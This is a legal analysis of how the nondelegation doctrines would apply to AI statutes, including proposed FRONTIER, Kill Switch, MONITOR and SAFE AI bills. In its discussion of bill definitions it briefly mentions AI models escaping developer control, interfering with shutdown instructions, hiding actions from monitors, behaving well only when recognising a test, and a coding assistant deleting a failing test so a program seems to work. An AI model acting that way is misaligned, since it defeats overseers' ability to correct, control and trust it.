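The Court passed up another opportunity to reconsider the nondelegation doctrine on June 22, 2026, when it declined to hear a Georgia refrigerants company's challenge to a 2020 law. The law directs the EPA to reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, by 85 percent by 2036. The company objected that Congress had left the EPA to decide how to divide the shrinking supply among businesses. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* describes the case as a chance to modify or replace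 the intelligible principle test. Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, writes that the justices "sidestepped" a wider fight over the limits on Congress's power.

A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. But accepting one takes only four votes, so either at least one of the three dissenters from the telephone case was unwilling to use this case to revisit the test, or no other justice was willing to join them.

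### Crimes that an agency defines

Challenges to a delegation may have a better chance when the agency's rules carry criminal penalties. In May 2021, Bureau of Land Management rangers saw Gregory Pheasant riding a motorcycle without a taillight at Moon Rocks, on federal land north of Reno, Nevada. He sped away, spraying them with rocks and dirt. A grand jury charged him with assault, resisting arrest and riding at night without a lighted taillight.

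A 1976 law tells the Secretary of the Interior to issue regulations "necessary" for the management, use and protection of public lands, and makes it a crime to break one knowingly and willfully. The maximum penalty is a $1,000 fine and a year in prison. In *USA v. Pheasant*, the defendant was charged with riding without a taillight, which one of these regulations prohibits but Congress itself never made a crime. The trial judge threw out the charge on the ground that the law gave the Secretary too little guidance. The Ninth Circuit reinstated it in an opinion by Miller (2025).

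The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026) relies mainly on *United States v. Grimaud*, a 1911 decision about a man who grazed sheep in a federal forest without a permit. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the prosecution because Congress itself had made it a crime to break the forest rules and had fixed the punishment. The brief also cites ordinary laws that work the same way. Federal drug officials, for instance, can add a substance to the list of controlled drugs, which makes selling it a crime.

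Pheasant accepts that the Secretary may write rules for public land, but he objects that Congress let the Secretary decide which acts are criminal, a power that the *Pheasant Petition* (2026) calls "near-unfettered". The Cato Institute's *Pheasant v. United States* (2026) emphasizes that the territory covers more than 240 million acres and compares the official who writes the rules to a one-person legislature.

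Two Ninth Circuit judges wanted the full court to rehear *United States v. Pheasant*. Judge Bumatay argued that Congress must define both the conduct that a criminal law forbids and the penalty. Judge VanDyke proposed a "meaningful constraint" test for delegations that carry criminal penalties. A scholar writing on the Notice & Comment blog reaches a conclusion close to Bumatay's, based on the original meaning of "legislative Powers".

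Precedent favors the government but leaves a little room for a challenge. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court said it was unclear whether Congress must give more specific guidance when an agency's rules carry criminal penalties. It did not have to decide, because the drug law in that case would have satisfied a stricter test. That law required the Attorney General to find an imminent hazard to public safety and consider factors such as the pattern of abuse before temporarily banning a drug. The 1976 land law sets no requirements that specific for a taillight rule.

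The docket for the Supreme Court's *Gregory W. Pheasant, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) suggests the petition attracted some interest. The government had declined to respond, and in March 2026 the Court asked for a response. Idaho and other states filed a supporting brief, as did federal public defenders. In August the Court listed the petition for the justices' private conference on September 28. The *Keller cert petition* (2026) raises the same question about criminal rules in another case and asks the justices to hold it until they have dealt with Pheasant's.

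### Three AI powers under both tests

#### Setting and revising a compute threshold

Suppose an AI law requires a license for models that could help someone cause mass casualties, and tells the Secretary of Commerce to set and revise a compute threshold that identifies those models. The law would easily satisfy the current test because Congress has chosen the policy and the boundary, and the Secretary updates the number as training methods change. This power is narrower than the FCC's power to keep redefining universal service.

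Gorsuch would probably accept that threshold too. How much computing power makes a model dangerous is partly a factual question that an agency can answer with tests. His objection would be that no number matches the danger exactly, so the Secretary has to decide how many harmless models to regulate to catch the harmful ones. Congress could weaken that objection by putting a starting figure in the statute, such as 10^26, and stating which findings justify changing it.

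A law that let the Secretary choose any threshold "as appropriate" would be riskier. A court applying the current test would look for guidance in the rest of the statute and usually find some. Gorsuch would see an official deciding who has to obey the law, much as the Attorney General did in *Gundy*. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover dozens more models, so he would be unlikely to consider the change a detail.

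#### Banning models that pose an "unacceptable risk"

A power to ban any model that poses an "unacceptable risk" is more vulnerable, because the phrase does not identify what is at risk or who must accept it. One Secretary might use it to ban models that help people build weapons, and another to ban models that threaten jobs or spread political falsehoods. If nothing else in the law narrowed the phrase, the delegation could fail even the present test, because the power would reach a large part of the economy and *Whitman* requires more guidance as the power grows.

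A court would probably try to read a broad AI law narrowly before deciding whether it was unconstitutional. In 1980 the Supreme Court considered a workplace safety law that let the Labor Department set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. The department had cut the permitted level of benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, without showing that the existing level was dangerous. Four justices read the law to require a finding of "significant risk", partly because a law without that requirement might have been an unconstitutional delegation. A judge could similarly read an AI law to allow bans only for serious physical danger, particularly if its opening sections discussed weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

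That workplace safety law is still in force. When the Court declined to hear a new challenge to it in July 2024, Thomas wrote the dissent in which he counted five justices interested in change. The law is therefore useful precedent for a broadly worded AI statute, but it is also the kind of law that he and Gorsuch most want to reconsider.

Under Gorsuch's test, "unacceptable risk" would almost certainly fail as a standard for domestic releases. Which risks society should accept in return for a useful technology is the central policy question in AI regulation, and the phrase leaves it entirely to the agency. His answer might change if the law covered only foreign access to models. In the telephone case, he acknowledged that delegations cause fewer problems in foreign affairs, where the President has powers of his own. Kavanaugh agrees, so Congress can most safely use broad language about AI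 in an export statute.

#### Making it a crime to break the agency's rules

Suppose the AI law says that anyone who willfully breaks a rule issued under it can go to prison for up to five years. *Grimaud* supports that clause, because Congress has created the offense and set the punishment. The rules would still have to stay within the subject of the statute, so a court could overturn a conviction under a rule about, say, office working hours at AI companies without questioning the criminal clause itself.

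Gorsuch and Bumatay would be much less comfortable. If the agency lowered its threshold in March, a start-up could commit a crime in April by releasing a model that it could lawfully have released in February. Congress could answer much of this criticism by defining the offense in the statute, for example as releasing a model without a required license or lying to the agency about test results. The agency's threshold would still affect who needed a license, just as the list of controlled drugs affects who is a drug dealer.

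The export order against Anthropic raises the same issue more sharply. As soon as the company received Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter, letting a Canadian use Fable 5 was potentially a crime. The present test permits this if the export statute authorized the letter, because Congress set the penalties in that statute. Under Bumatay's approach, a private letter would be a very weak substitute for a criminal law, although the government would reply that foreign affairs call for more flexibility.

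Pheasant's argument would not threaten civil regulation even if the Supreme Court adopted it. A court that rejected an AI law's criminal clause could leave the license requirement, civil fines and court orders in place. For a company as large as OpenAI or Google, those measures might provide most of the incentive to comply anyway.

### When the power goes to a private body

All these examples involve a government official. Some proposals for AI regulation rely instead on private auditors or technical organizations, partly because governments have trouble hiring enough people who can test a frontier model. A different rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, applies to these proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes it as a ban on giving a private actor "unsupervised governmental authority". The ban covers authority granted by Congress,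 the President or an agency, so an agency cannot avoid it by choosing the auditors on its own initiative.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A federal law let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with representatives of most of the miners, set maximum hours for the entire industry. They could set minimum wages for a district in a similar way. Both bound companies that had not agreed to them. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they regulated.

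Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

#### The telephone fund's administrator

The Universal Service Administrative Company, a private nonprofit owned by an association of telephone companies, runs the telephone fund. It estimates the fund's costs and adds up the companies' expected revenue, and the FCC uses these figures to set the rate. The challengers complained that the FCC approved the figures without real scrutiny.

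Kagan held that an agency may take a private company's recommendations if the agency keeps the power to decide. The FCC appoints the administrator's board, approves its budget and alone sets the rate. The administrator cannot make policy and must follow the FCC's rules. A company that objects to one of the administrator's decisions can ask the FCC to review it without deferring to the administrator.

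She also rejected the Fifth Circuit's theory that combining two lawful arrangements could produce an unlawful one. One doctrine concerns whether an agency is exercising legislative power, and the other concerns whether a private body is exercising governmental power. Coming close to violating both does not amount to a violation of either. An AI law that gave an agency broad discretion and also used private auditors would therefore have to pass each test, but not a stricter combined test.

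Justice Jackson joined the majority, but in a short concurrence she questioned whether the private nondelegation doctrine is viable at all. No other justice joined her concurrence, and Kagan's opinion treats the doctrine as settled law.

#### Horse racing

The horse racing cases show how much supervision of a private rulemaker courts may require. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional because the FTC could not reject a rule over policy disagreements.

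Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit agreed that the rulemaking part was now constitutional, but it struck down the enforcement part because the authority could investigate people, demand records, impose penalties and go to court, and the FTC usually became involved only after a penalty. The Eighth Circuit upheld the law, also in 2024.

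In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuit rulings and told both courts to reconsider them in light of the telephone case. The telephone case helps the authority, because the FTC can review the authority's penalties afresh. But it does not fully answer the Fifth Circuit's concern, because the challengers there objected to the administrator's role in calculating a rate, not to a power to investigate and punish people.

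### Auditors who decide whether a model may be released

Suppose an AI law forbids a developer to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless an approved private auditor certifies that it is "reasonably safe". The auditor decides what that means, and nobody in government can change the result. If the auditor refuses, the developer cannot sell a model that may have cost billions of dollars to build. Such a law would probably be unconstitutional because it puts a licensing decision in private hands.

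The government's one respectable defense would rest on *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), in which the Court upheld a law that began federal tobacco inspection at a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for it. Congress had written the rule and made only its operation depend on a private decision. The government could argue that the release ban is likewise Congress's rule, with an auditor's certificate as its condition. But the tobacco growers could only accept or reject a complete set of rules, whereas the AI auditor would be creating the safety standard while conducting its audits.

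The problem is smaller if the auditor applies a standard the agency has written. For example, an agency might require a developer to show that its model fails specified tests on making biological weapons. An auditor who runs those tests and reports the score is exercising technical judgment, not making policy. Under federal workplace rules, private laboratories already certify electrical equipment in a similar way, and the government decides which laboratories qualify.

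Tests of frontier models rarely give such clear results. A tester may have to judge whether a model's partial help with a dangerous experiment matters, or whether the model behaved well only because it recognized the test. The more judgment a verdict requires, the more important it is that an official can review it.

Kagan's reasons for approving the telephone fund's administrator suggest what supervision would cure the defect:

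- The agency adopts the safety standard and can change it.
- It approves auditors and can remove them.
- A developer can ask the agency to reconsider a refusal without deferring to the auditor.
- The agency, not the auditor, makes the final decision about release.

The FCC appoints its administrator's board, but the agency need not do the same for an auditing firm. An auditor with many private clients is less like a part of the agency, and the power to withdraw the auditor's approval should give the agency enough control. The last two requirements are much harder to omit, because without them the private auditor's verdict is binding.

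Review also has to be prompt. If an auditor's refusal takes effect immediately and the agency needs a year to hear an appeal, the model may be obsolete before an official looks at it. Courts generally examine an agency's legal power more closely than how often it uses that power, so the statute as a whole might survive a challenge despite slow appeals. A developer waiting for its appeal could still argue that nobody in government was supervising the auditor's decision. A deadline of a few weeks, with authority for the agency to allow release in the meantime, would largely answer that complaint.

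The agency also needs staff who can understand the audit. A court would not necessarily strike down a law because officials usually agreed with the auditors, but the supervision would mean little if the officials had no basis for disagreeing. Private auditing can therefore only partly solve the government's shortage of experts.

Standards organizations need similar treatment. An agency can review a private technical standard and, if it is suitable, adopt that version as a federal rule. If the law instead required developers to follow whatever the organization published in future, the organization could change their legal duties without any official's approval. To prevent this, the agency would have to review each new version before it became binding, as the FTC now can with racing rules.

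Who controls the private body also matters. If a standards board made up of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could block a start-up's model, the start-up would have almost the same complaint as the small coal companies in 1936. Independent board members would reduce the conflict of interest, but the board would still need government review, because the constitutional objection applies even to an honest and disinterested private body.

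Under the Fifth Circuit's 2024 reasoning in the racing cases, a court could strike down an auditor's power to demand internal records, search offices or impose fines, even if the agency controlled every safety standard. An auditor can inspect a model at the developer's invitation and report what it finds without that legal risk. An agency that wants auditors to detect violations would do better to have them refer the evidence to the agency's lawyers, who can decide whether to bring a case.

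## Writing an AI statute that would survive both tests

A member of Congress who wants to give an agency power over frontier models has to choose between general and precise words. A law that tells the Commerce Department to "regulate dangerous AI models" will still fit whatever developers build in 2035, but a Secretary who uses it to require licenses will face the objection that Congress never mentioned them. If the law instead requires a license to release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the Secretary's power to require one will be clear. But by 2030 that threshold might cover hundreds of ordinary models, and it would miss a dangerous one whose developer had found a way to train it with fewer operations.

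Congress can avoid much of this trouble by stating precisely what the agency may do, while leaving it discretion to decide which models are dangerous enough to justify using those powers. A precise grant of power satisfies the major questions doctrine, and the nondelegation doctrine leaves room for this kind of technical judgment.

### The Atomic Energy Act as a benchmark

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 shows how clearly Congress can write a licensing power. It bars anyone from manufacturing, possessing, using or exporting a nuclear facility "except under and in accordance with a license issued by the Commission", which is now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI statute might similarly bar anyone from releasing a frontier model except under a license from the Secretary of Commerce. That wording would probably be clear enough even for Justice Gorsuch, who wants the most specific language.

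The Act gives looser guidance on when to refuse a license. The commission may not license a commercial reactor if it thinks the license would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. This standard is broad, but it identifies the interests at stake, and the Supreme Court has upheld standards at least as general. The Act also lets the commission decide by rule which equipment counts as a covered facility, based on whether it can use nuclear material in ways that matter to national security or public health. Congress thus combined a fixed power with a flexible definition of what it covers, at a time when the technology was very new.

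Even this Act is clear only about the activities it lists. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit held that the Act did not let the commission license a private site in Texas for storing spent reactor fuel, and cited the major questions doctrine as an additional reason. The Supreme Court reversed in 2025 because the challengers had no right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the Act covers such sites. An AI law that requires a license to release a model would leave a similar gap if an agency later wanted to license training or a company's internal use.

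### Four bills that would let the government stop a model

Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would all let officials stop a model, but on different grounds.

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) began in July with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's entry for the bill. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues report that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version. The July text would have blocked new state rules on developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, but the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

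| Bill | Power over models | When officials may use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce may suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | House bill, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval to release a model | Before each release of an advanced model | Senate bill, introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce may block a release or order an emergency halt | Unacceptable danger | House discussion draft |
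| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security may restrict or shut down a model | After a defined incident | House bill, introduced July 23 |

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July text lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an "emergency order suspending or restricting a frontier developer's development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The Secretary may limit an order to certain users, purposes or channels, and so could block a model's hacking functions and leave the rest running. Because the text expressly covers deployment, a developer would have difficulty arguing that Congress had not authorized a deployment ban.

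The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. A model's threat to jobs or spread of political falsehoods would not justify using this power. The definition would easily pass the current nondelegation test and would satisfy much of Gorsuch's, although the Secretary would still decide how likely a disaster must be before a risk is "material".

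The FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent" needs to be more precise. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But a catastrophic risk is a chance of future harm, and that chance can be present today even if any attack is ten years away. Read literally, the definition could let the Secretary use an emergency power against any model that carries the risk at all. A judge might rely on the ordinary meaning of "imminent" instead. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a finding that the harm is likely within, say, 90 days unless the Secretary acts.

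The bill limits how long the orders last. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making new findings.

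Under the bill's rules on judicial review, a developer could bring a nondelegation claim on the first day, because the July text preserves constitutional challenges to the emergency power. A major questions argument concerns the statute's meaning, so the developer would have to wait for a final order to raise it. A court might never hear that argument if the Secretary let the provisional order lapse. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, well within the 45-day limit. Congress could fix this by letting a judge decide within a few days whether a provisional order falls within the Act.

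One unusual clause would stop officials from avoiding these procedures by making the emergency section the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not rely on another statute for that purpose unless it expressly referred to this section. In effect, Congress would be writing its own clear-statement rule for AI. But the clause might not stop another letter like the one to Anthropic, because the Commerce Department could argue that it was acting to keep a model from foreign military intelligence rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

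Other parts of the July text give officials clear authority only for modest uses. For example, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. An official might treat this as a license requirement and reject filings from developers that seemed unsafe. The bill gives no grounds for rejecting them, and a court would probably see the rejections as a major power that Congress had not granted.

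The bill has an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write the rules, but it provides for appointing this official only in its list of definitions. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes this. An earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, had a separate section to establish an AI safety review office. A poorly defined office does not violate either doctrine, but it invites disputes about who holds which powers. The July text avoids that problem for emergency orders by giving the final decision to the Secretary.

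### Shutdowns under the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill. Lieu said it would give the government "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to "take action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of a covered incident. The bill expressly includes stopping the model from answering requests, cutting off its users and shutting it down. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's computer networks. The bill grants the shutdown power about as clearly as the FRONTIER Act does.

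The order can come only after a covered incident, which includes unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or a model hiding its actions from a monitor. Gorsuch accepts laws that take effect when an official finds a stated fact, and ten deaths are a much more definite fact than an "unacceptable risk".

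But the bill also covers any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That could include a model that attacks a power grid, but also a coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that a program seems to work. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes the power as covering AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", yet the bill does not require any harm in a loss-of-control scenario. The duty to act proportionately would help the developer of the coding assistant, since nobody could justify a national shutdown over a deleted test, but a better definition would exclude such cases from the start.

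The bill sets no time limit on a shutdown order. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This gives it faster access to a judge than the FRONTIER Act does for statutory claims, but once the order survives review, the government never has to justify it again.

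### Approval and pace: MONITOR and SAFE AI

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and consider it close to the Trump administration's current practice of asking developers to wait. A formal requirement would at least give a rejected developer a decision to challenge in court.

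By making approval a condition of release, the bill would plainly authorize the agency to withhold approval, so the major questions doctrine would pose little threat to this part of it. The outcome of a nondelegation challenge would depend on the grounds for refusal. A bill that told the agency to approve any model unless its release would create a substantial risk of mass casualties would be very safe. A bill that told the agency to approve models "in the public interest" would probably pass the present test, partly because of the 1943 radio case, but fail Gorsuch's. Because the bill relies on independent verification organizations to evaluate models, the agency would also have to keep the final decision.

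A licensing law also needs a rule for what happens when the agency doesn't answer an application. Treating silence as refusal would let officials ban a model without giving any reason for a court to examine, while treating it as approval may let dangerous models through when the agency is short-staffed. Congress could set a 60-day deadline, with one possible 30-day extension, and let the developer release the model if the agency hasn't given written reasons for refusing by then.

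The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous release. If the law used the phrase "unacceptably dangerous" without explaining it, the Secretary would lack guidance, as an agency would under a ban on "unacceptable risk". Standards limited to named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would supply most of that guidance.

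In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the bill's emergency power as authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger." That power would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. For much of that time, the Secretary might have to judge danger without a federal safety standard, so the emergency clause needs its own definition of danger.

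The draft's most legally risky provisions concern the speed of AI progress. They would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limits on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

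The draft expressly mentions limits on growth, so a developer could not easily argue that Congress never considered them. But the inputs to a model include chips, data, electricity and researchers, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to let CAISI cap all of them. The automated research ban is more vulnerable because it depends on how much an agency can demand under the word "oversight". If Congress wants that ban, it should write that CAISI "may prohibit AI research that proceeds without human approval of each training run", or something equally specific.

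Nondelegation is a bigger concern for the growth limits. AI capability has no agreed unit, and a statute that lets officials limit growth without specifying what makes growth too fast leaves the main policy choice to them. Congress could tie the limit to a purpose, such as giving a company time to finish required safety tests before it trains a substantially more capable model. CAISI could then calculate the delay from how long the tests take. A court would find this limit much easier to uphold than a general power to decide how fast the industry should advance.

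### Changing a compute threshold by rule

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models, but it can also miss dangerous ones as training methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed to match a model trained today with 10^26 operations halves each year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10^25 operations would be enough, and a law with a 10^26 threshold would not cover it.

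The FRONTIER Act's July text lets the Under Secretary raise the 10^26 threshold by rule but never lower it. This is the safest way to delegate the decision, because the agency can release companies from the law but cannot bring new ones under it. The Under Secretary must review the threshold every two years, and any change takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

This caution creates a contradiction, because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers models with catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient training methods. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, which the Under Secretary cannot do. The emergency power would not help, because it applies only to models that meet the definition.

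The clause on revising the number also contains a drafting error. It refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no such subsection. The drafters evidently changed letters into numbers without updating the reference, since *l* is the twelfth letter and paragraph 12 defines a frontier model. A court would probably correct the mistake, but a developer facing a $1 million daily penalty would certainly raise it in its defense.

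The sponsors of the July text wanted to spare small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill for tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". The requirement to hire a licensed verification organization, for instance, applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But emergency orders can reach anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, which by 2030 could include many smaller companies.

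The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold by cost instead of operations, covering AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at prevailing cloud computing prices. If that sum buys 10^26 operations today and prices halve, it will buy 2 × 10^26. The threshold in operations therefore rises without a new rule, but an existing model might also fall out of coverage because computing became cheaper.

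The Secretary must update this definition every year, and no provision limits how far or in which direction it can change. The factors to consider include anything else "the Secretary determines relevant". This is much riskier than the FRONTIER Act's approach. A Secretary could lower the cost figure to $1 million, or try to replace it with a different test. The courts might stop the more extreme changes by reading "update" to allow only modest ones, as the Supreme Court read "modify" in the telephone and student-loan cases, but it would be simpler for Congress to write the limits itself.

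A 2024 congressional bill set a 10^26 threshold and required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes at least every two years, leaving Congress to decide whether to adopt them. This arrangement raises no delegation problem, but an outdated threshold would remain in force until Congress acted.

A better compromise would let the agency raise or lower the number within a range set by Congress. A decrease could expire after two years unless both chambers passed an ordinary law to extend it. This would avoid the problem with letting the House or Senate cancel a decrease by itself, since the Supreme Court banned such one-house vetoes in 1983.

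Congress could also define covered models by their abilities. That would cover a small model that could help make a biological weapon, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model. A compute threshold gives clearer warning, which matters most if breaking the rules is a crime. Congress could combine the two by using the threshold to determine who must run tests and the results to determine whether the agency may block the model.

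### Findings, time limits and fallbacks

A statute that tells an agency to "consider" public safety gives it less guidance than one that forbids it to act until it finds a specific danger, because an official can consider a factor and then ignore it. Congress can avoid a dispute over whether listed factors are binding, like the one in the telephone-fund case, by writing that the Secretary "may refuse a license only if" the evidence shows a stated risk.

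Required findings also help a court review the decision. If the Secretary has to explain which tests a model failed and why a smaller restriction would not work, a judge can check the explanation without running the tests. But detailed reports cannot make up for a statute that does not specify what the Secretary should look for.

Time limits are useful mainly for emergency powers, where officials have to act on weak evidence. They make it harder to turn a temporary order into a permanent licensing system. The FRONTIER Act has a 90-day limit, but the lack of a cap on renewals weakens it. Congress could allow two renewals and then require the government to ask a court, or Congress itself, for more time. LawAI, a legal research group, wanted "somewhat stronger federal authorities" than an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan contained. Firm limits would make it safer to grant those powers.

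A severability clause tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. Neither the FRONTIER Act's July text nor the Kill Switch Act has one. Courts usually keep the rest of a law anyway, but a clause would reduce the risk that a constitutional defect in one power would also end a useful reporting requirement. Congress should also identify provisions that courts must keep or strike down together. For example, if a court struck down the hearing procedure for emergency orders, the Secretary should lose the power to issue them.

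Severability does not help an agency that loses under the major questions doctrine, because the court has not struck down any part of the law. To prepare for such a loss, Congress should grant separate powers to require reports, order tests, restrict particular uses and ban release. A court that read the power to ban release narrowly would then leave the smaller powers intact.

A fallback provision replaces a rule that a court strikes down. Congress included one in a 1985 budget law, which gave the head of its auditing office a role in ordering spending cuts. The Supreme Court struck down that role in 1986, but the law's fallback procedure left the final decision to Congress and the President. An AI law could similarly provide that, if a court strikes down the licensing section, developers must notify the government and wait 30 days before release. The fallback has to be lawful by itself,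 so it should not depend on the same vague standard as the section it replaces.

### A clause redrafted

The Kill Switch Act's rulemaking clause is a good candidate for repair, because the rest of the bill depends on it. It provides that the Secretary "shall update by rule the definitions for the terms 'covered entity' and 'covered technology'" every year. The Secretary must consider burdens on small businesses, national security abilities, how companies make their models available, and any other factor the Secretary thinks relevant. Here is a possible replacement:

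> (1) "Covered technology" means a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. (2) The Secretary may by rule change that number to any number from 10^25 to 10^28, but only if the Secretary finds, from published test results, that the new number better separates models that can cause 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from models that cannot. (3) A rule that lowers the number takes effect 90 days after publication and expires after two years, unless Congress extends it by law. (4) The Secretary may not change any other part of this definition or the definition of "covered entity". (5) If a court holds clause (2) invalid, the number in clause (1) applies.

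Suppose tests in 2028 show that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can disable a hospital network without human help. Under the original clause, the Secretary could respond by covering every AI system with more than a million users. Under the redraft, the Secretary could lower the threshold to 2 × 10^25 operations, publish the test results and bring similar models under the law for two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the technology would still be exempt, because the definition of a covered entity includes that revenue threshold.

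| Change | What it cures | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Operations instead of cost | Coverage no longer depends on cloud prices | Which operations count as training |
| A fixed range | The Secretary cannot extend the law to ordinary software | Gorsuch may think a tenfold decrease is too large to be a detail |
| A required finding | The Secretary has a stated purpose, and a court can check the evidence | How many harmless models the law may cover to catch the dangerous ones |
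| Expiry of a lower number | Congress must approve any lasting expansion | A dangerous model may escape if Congress does nothing |
| A fallback number | The law keeps working if the power to revise fails | Other sections could still be invalid |

The definition of training could cause the most litigation. A developer might train a small model on the answers of a much larger one. Counting the large model's operations may put the small one above the threshold, but excluding them could let the developer stay below it and still end up with a very capable model. Congress could settle this by counting the operations used to produce training data, unless the developer obtained the data from an unrelated company.

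A dangerous model could, however, remain outside the law during the 90-day delay. Congress could allow an immediate decrease in an emergency, but then a start-up might become subject to a shutdown order overnight. It would be fairer to let the Secretary restrict the particular model for 30 days, on a written finding of imminent danger, while the ordinary rule took effect for everyone else.

The redraft determines which models the law covers, but not when the Secretary may shut one down. A developer could still object to an order based on the bill's broad definition of a loss-of-control scenario. Congress should therefore limit the definition to conduct that has caused serious harm or would probably have done so if no one had stopped it.

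## Whether courts should impose these limits on AI regulation

A carefully drafted AI law can satisfy both doctrines, but judges still have to decide how strictly to enforce them. Supporters of strict enforcement worry about a President who can choose which AI models Americans may use. Critics worry that the government will be unable to stop a dangerous model because Congress has not passed the right law in time. Much of the dispute depends on how Presidents, legislators and judges behave, and there is some evidence about all three.

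### Power in one person's hands

An official who can refuse licenses can help friendly developers and punish hostile ones. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department gave different reasons for acting against Anthropic in 2026, but the officials responsible all worked for the same President.

Congress used to be able to limit a President's control over such decisions by giving the power to an independent agency, whose leaders he could dismiss only for a good reason. The five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, served seven-year terms, and the law let the President remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democratic appointees, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.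 Slaughter sued to get her job back.

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone, so he must be free to dismiss the officials who exercise it for him. The FTC exercises that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases itself or sues companies. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners.

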